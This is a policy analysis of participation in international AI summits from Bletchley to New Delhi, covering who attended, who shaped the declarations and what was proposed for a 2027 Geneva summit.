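These lists count organisations, so they do not show how many people each one sent or who got to speak. However, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) shows that Sunak planned to convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" on Bletchley's second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) reported that his first session was for senior representatives of a few governments, the EU and the United Nations, and that the leading AI companies joined the second.

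The plan for governments to test new models before release emerged that day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. All ten countries are rich. The other 18 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya, are not listed. Nor is any civil society group, although the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions that civil society representatives took part in that day's meetings.

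Britain could argue that testing for national security risks requires a small group of trusted partners. But expertise in frontier models does not explain the selection. The group included Australia, which had no leading developer, but not China, home to Alibaba and Tencent, which were both on the guest list. The participants did promise to help developing countries build their own testing capability.

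The criticism that rich countries controlled the important decisions is largely correct for the summits of 2023 and 2024. A broader group was invited to the opening day than settled the practical arrangements.

### What 600,000 visitors means

Alanoca and Okolo compare attendance of 100 at Bletchley, more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. The Bletchley figure is probably too low, since the UK government put it at about 150 in the chair's summary. More importantly, the three figures count different things.

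The Indian total of about 600,000 in-person attendees comes from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The state broadcaster's report, Akashvani News' *India AI Impact Summit & Expo provides common platform* (2026), gives a "footfall" of more than 500,000. Footfall normally counts entries, so a student who came on three days would count three times. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21* (2026) reports that midway through the week, the technology minister said just over 300,000 people had registered. The organisers then paused registration because the site was full. If few people registered after that, the average visitor must have come about twice.

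Most of these people came to an exhibition. The minister said nearly 250,000 visitors had toured it by then, most of them under 30. Davison (2026) reported from the venue in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* that many visitors hoped to find a job or funding for a non-profit project.

The leaders' sessions were much smaller. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026) announced more than 20 heads of state and government, about 60 ministers and their deputies, and about 100 chief executives and founders. That is about 180 people, or fewer than one for every 3,000 visits the organisers recorded. The prime minister's office also expected 150 academics and 400 technology chiefs, vice-presidents and philanthropists, but listed no category for civil society or trade unions.

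On 19 February, heads of state, ministers and senior officials of international organisations met in a Leaders' Plenary. Executives and government leaders then discussed investment, research, supply chains and AI deployment at a CEO Roundtable. Gupta points out that labour leaders and human rights defenders had no meeting of comparable rank.

He also analysed the programme of 793 public events and found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of them. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%, which left roughly 200 events for everyone else, including universities and international organisations. The figures are approximate, and organisers do not necessarily control what speakers say. But the figures do show that government bodies and business chose the topics of most panels, and that the Indian state had a larger share of that power than business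 did.

### How many African countries took part

Nalwoga reports that only 11 African countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but the official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. A late signature probably does not explain the difference, because an earlier list of 89 names in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) includes the same 12. She also says that 92 countries attended, but 92 is the number of endorsers, including two organisations. More than 100 countries sent delegations.

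Correcting the count hardly affects her argument. Twelve of Africa's 54 United Nations members (22%) endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 78 of the other 139 (56%). African countries make up 28% of the United Nations, but they were 11% of the governments invited to Bletchley, 5% in Seoul and 13% of those that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Moving the summit to the Global South therefore did little to increase Africa's share.

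It is less clear that anyone excluded them. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital, and a government can stay away because it disagrees with a text or expects little from it. Nalwoga herself suggests the cause was either poor consultation or a mismatch with African priorities. Ten months earlier, 52 African governments had signed the Africa Declaration in Kigali, so they do sign texts on AI when they see a reason to. But only two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, went to New Delhi, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo, so few Africans there were senior enough to bargain with the other leaders.

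India changed the agenda, which is strong evidence against the claim that rich countries always set it. But the AI Now Institute warns against treating the Global South as a single political actor. India has its own technology companies, which sell software to other developing countries, and its interests differ from those of Malawi or Togo.

### How organisers and circumstances keep people out

An invitation list is the most obvious barrier. Earlier summits were by invitation, whereas India let anyone register. S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's senior official, said that everyone was welcome except on the 19th, the leaders' day (Lokmat Times, 2026). *India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only* (Gaurav, 2026) reported that the organisers closed the exhibition that day and restricted the convention centre to people with invitations. Krishnan said they wanted to spare the public the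 inconvenience of the security restrictions.

The day before, delegates had to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm so that the prime minister could host a dinner for state guests and business leaders, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit restricted access for delegates on Wednesday, Thursday* (2026). Crowds also limited access, though no one intended this. Delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations had moved to private dinners in nearby hotels, where people from technology, development and civil society were less likely to meet.

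People who are admitted to a summit may still get poor slots in the programme. Alanoca and Okolo describe a panel with Karen Hao and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, which they call the only women-only panel of the summit. The organisers scheduled it in a distant room for the last session of the last day. A single panel is weak evidence, but ministers and executives seldom stay to the end of a conference, so campaigners in late slots mostly speak to other campaigners.

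Nelson also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. These dates made travel harder for many people in East Asia and the Muslim world, including countries that India hoped to represent.

High costs and visa requirements keep some people from attending. Gupta reported hotel rooms in Delhi at up to $6,000 a night. Few visitors are likely to have paid that much, but a company can absorb inflated prices more easily than a charity in Lusaka can. Late planning makes this worse, because cheap flights sell out and visa applications take time. Hickok and colleagues add that the summits have no permanent secretariat and no transparent procedure for choosing hosts, so small organisations cannot budget for them years ahead.

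The drafting schedule was probably a more serious barrier than any of these. The New Delhi declaration was almost final six days before the first public event, so nothing said at any of the 793 events could have changed it much.

### Whether a small circle defined the risks

In 2023 civil society groups that had taken part in the Bletchley discussions objected to "framing a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts". Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data, quotes their statement in the Deccan Herald. Groups concerned with extreme risks were well represented at the summit. The guest list includes the Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, as well as developers that had warned about the technology they were building.

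People outside these groups also took part in the discussion. According to the UK government, participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and some argued that wider social harms could pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. It also reported that many wanted governments to address present and future dangers together. The British chair wrote this account and had reason to make the meeting sound inclusive, but Tennison, a critic of the summit, also sees the influence of civil society in it.

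People with concerns other than extreme risks had less influence on what happened next. Britain's new institute, the plan for testing models, the international scientific report and companies' promises in Seoul all concentrated on advanced AI. The main announcement on other concerns was an £80 million programme on AI for development, mostly in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. The experts on extreme risks therefore had more success in turning their concerns into institutions, although they did not silence anyone.

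They then also lost control of the agenda. The New Delhi declaration omits both catastrophic risk and discrimination, a choice neither camp of experts would have made. Host governments' desire for investment explains that text better than the influence of a circle of safety researchers does.

It is still reasonable to worry that a few scientists have too much influence, because an error of judgement by Yoshua Bengio could affect both the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel. But the panel's members come from all five United Nations regions, and Bengio's co-chair is a journalist, so it is harder for one research community alone to decide what counts as a risk.

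### The defence of small meetings

Defenders of exclusive summits can point to their results. The testing plan came from a session with ten countries and ten companies, and the most detailed safety promises came from Seoul, where only 50 organisations took part. The much larger summits in Paris and New Delhi produced nothing comparable on safety. Even Tennison, who calls Bletchley "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", thinks it came closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments that placed real requirements on technology companies.

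Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as too crowded, with too many agendas. It recommends that smaller groups of experts or neighbouring countries develop solutions, which governments could then spread at larger gatherings.

Four summits are too few to establish that size made the difference. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new one opposed international rules that its predecessor had been willing to discuss. New Delhi also held small leaders' sessions, which did not produce specific safety commitments either. The early promises were less solid than they looked, since most developers that had agreed to testing were slow to provide access.

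The argument justifies short guest lists, but not leaving a particular group off them. A session with ten governments and ten companies could have included a trade union and two rights organisations without becoming unmanageable. Chatham House itself warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power.

### The case for having companies in the room

In 2023 almost no government had the legal power to demand a model for testing. If the companies had been absent from Bletchley, governments could have agreed on a testing plan but would have had no models to test. Governments also needed to learn what the developers knew about their own systems.

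This reply is strong when the question is how a model works or what safeguards are feasible, but much weaker when governments are deciding what companies should owe the public. A developer has useful evidence about the cost of a rule, but it also has an interest in the answer, so officials need someone present who can challenge it. The EU's way of handling this conflict was to ask independent experts to draft its Code of Practice and then let companies decide whether to sign.

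The need for technical knowledge also does little to explain New Delhi's CEO Roundtable, whose announced topics were mainly commercial. India understandably wanted investment, but a minister who wants a company to build a data centre has a reason to be gentle about its safety record. The AI Now Institute fears that voluntary commitments made in such settings create "the illusion of progress" while the companies carry on as before.

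### What New Delhi's open doors achieved

India deserves credit for opening its summit to the public. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Davison about conversations in the corridors with young people who were using AI to start businesses and social projects. The Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to the city, and their side event drew more than 400 people from governments, companies and other organisations. Many of these people would have had no reason to expect an invitation to the Bletchley summit.

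Members of the public could attend India's AI summit but could not take part in its negotiations. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) quotes attendees who found the event accessible to far more people than earlier summits, with fewer of the senior figures who make policy. An Indian student could see new products, question a researcher and perhaps find an employer, but could not comment on a draft of the declaration or hear the leaders discuss it.

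New Delhi's openness therefore addresses the complaint that summits are closed to ordinary people, but not Hickok and colleagues' complaint that organisers invite people to talk and then decide without them.

### Whether other forums escape the criticism

Companies lobby over binding laws too, and a large developer can afford more lobbyists than a charity can. But with the EU's AI Act, opponents have a published proposal to challenge and elected members who can amend it. For example, the Parliament and Council kept the duty to register exemptions from the high-risk rules after civil society groups had defended it against the Commission. Their protest may not have been the reason, and the delay to the high-risk rules still went ahead. The Act is more open to the criticism that rich countries dominate, because governments outside the EU had no vote on it.

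The G7 moved closer to AI companies in June 2026, when France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups to the summit in Évian. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Brookings calls this unprecedented, and does not report a comparable lunch for unions or rights groups. France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, but the G7's own members are all rich. The leaders still called for stronger protection of children, including AI systems designed to suit a user's age.

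The AI for Good Global Commission gives executives a more lasting role than a single lunch does. The United Nations agency ITU launched it in July 2026 with about 44 members. Its co-chairs are Rwandan president Paul Kagame and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. Other members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) presented the commission as an attempt to connect the executives building advanced AI with politicians from around the world.

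The commission answers the criticism about which countries are represented but strengthens the one about corporate influence. Four of the eight countries that Brookings names as members (Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo) are African, a much higher share than at any of the summits, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. But it also gives Benioff, a software executive, the same formal rank as a president. His company, Salesforce, sells AI products to governments, so he has a commercial interest in how quickly they adopt AI. This danger is limited because the commission cannot make binding rules. It also plans to add members, according to the AI for Good Global Commission, and these could include representatives of workers or users.

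ITU has faced this complaint before. Alanoca and Okolo report that almost half of the speakers at its 2025 AI for Good summit came from technology companies. They also allege that organisers censored the researcher Abeba Birhane on AI's effects on society.

Bodies made up only of states, such as BRICS and the planned World AI Cooperation Organization, give neither companies nor civil society a vote, but a government can still argue for its national champion's interests. The new organisation does better on equality between countries, at least formally, since each member will have one vote. The United Nations Dialogue goes furthest in combining equal access for states with consultation of everyone else, although civil society groups still complained that they had few chances to engage governments directly. Including more groups was also easier there because participants had no decisions to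 make.

### Proposals for the Geneva summit

Most proposals for the 2027 summit focus on the months before it opens. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends regular, open consultations on a published timetable, and working groups or steering committees that let outsiders help draft the agenda and the final text. It also recommends that organisers publish the submissions they receive and explain how these affected their decisions.

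Publishing the explanation may be the most useful of these steps. If Switzerland released a draft declaration in March 2027, three months before the summit, a disability group could propose a sentence on accessible AI. The Swiss government could still reject it, but would have to give a reason that journalists and other governments could read. Diplomats may object, as the chair of the Council of Europe's negotiations did, that public drafts make compromise harder. But they could negotiate in private and still publish a text before and after.

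The Global Network Initiative also asks for help with travel and visas, and for consultations at events that civil society already attends, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa. Alanoca and Okolo add that Switzerland should choose dates that work for people from different regions, and should stop giving campaigners the last slots in remote rooms. Travel support need not be expensive. If a trip to Geneva cost 3,000 francs, 100 grants would cost 300,000 francs, or 5% of the roughly 6 million that the government expects to spend on the main event. People who need visas would still depend on the Swiss authorities deciding their applications in time.

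More seats will not help much if civil society and ministers continue to meet in separate buildings. Hickok and colleagues propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They also want someone to check whether participants kept their earlier promises, which is no one's responsibility while each host starts afresh. A short public report in Geneva on the Seoul and New Delhi commitments would be a simple start, and companies would know that the next host might publish one too.

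Tennison suggests that Switzerland draw on its experience of direct democracy to give the public a voice. In 2023, a People's Panel of 11 members of the public set a small precedent by following events around the Bletchley summit and publishing recommendations. The panel was too small to represent the world's population, but its members had no product to sell or organisation to fund.

The AI Now Institute questions whether campaigners should take part in summits at all, because it thinks they have more power in national politics and in local disputes over data centres. A group with two staff may well achieve more by opposing a weak law at home than by spending a week at a summit in Geneva. But if such groups stay away, the companies will still attend, and the host can still describe the summit as open to all.
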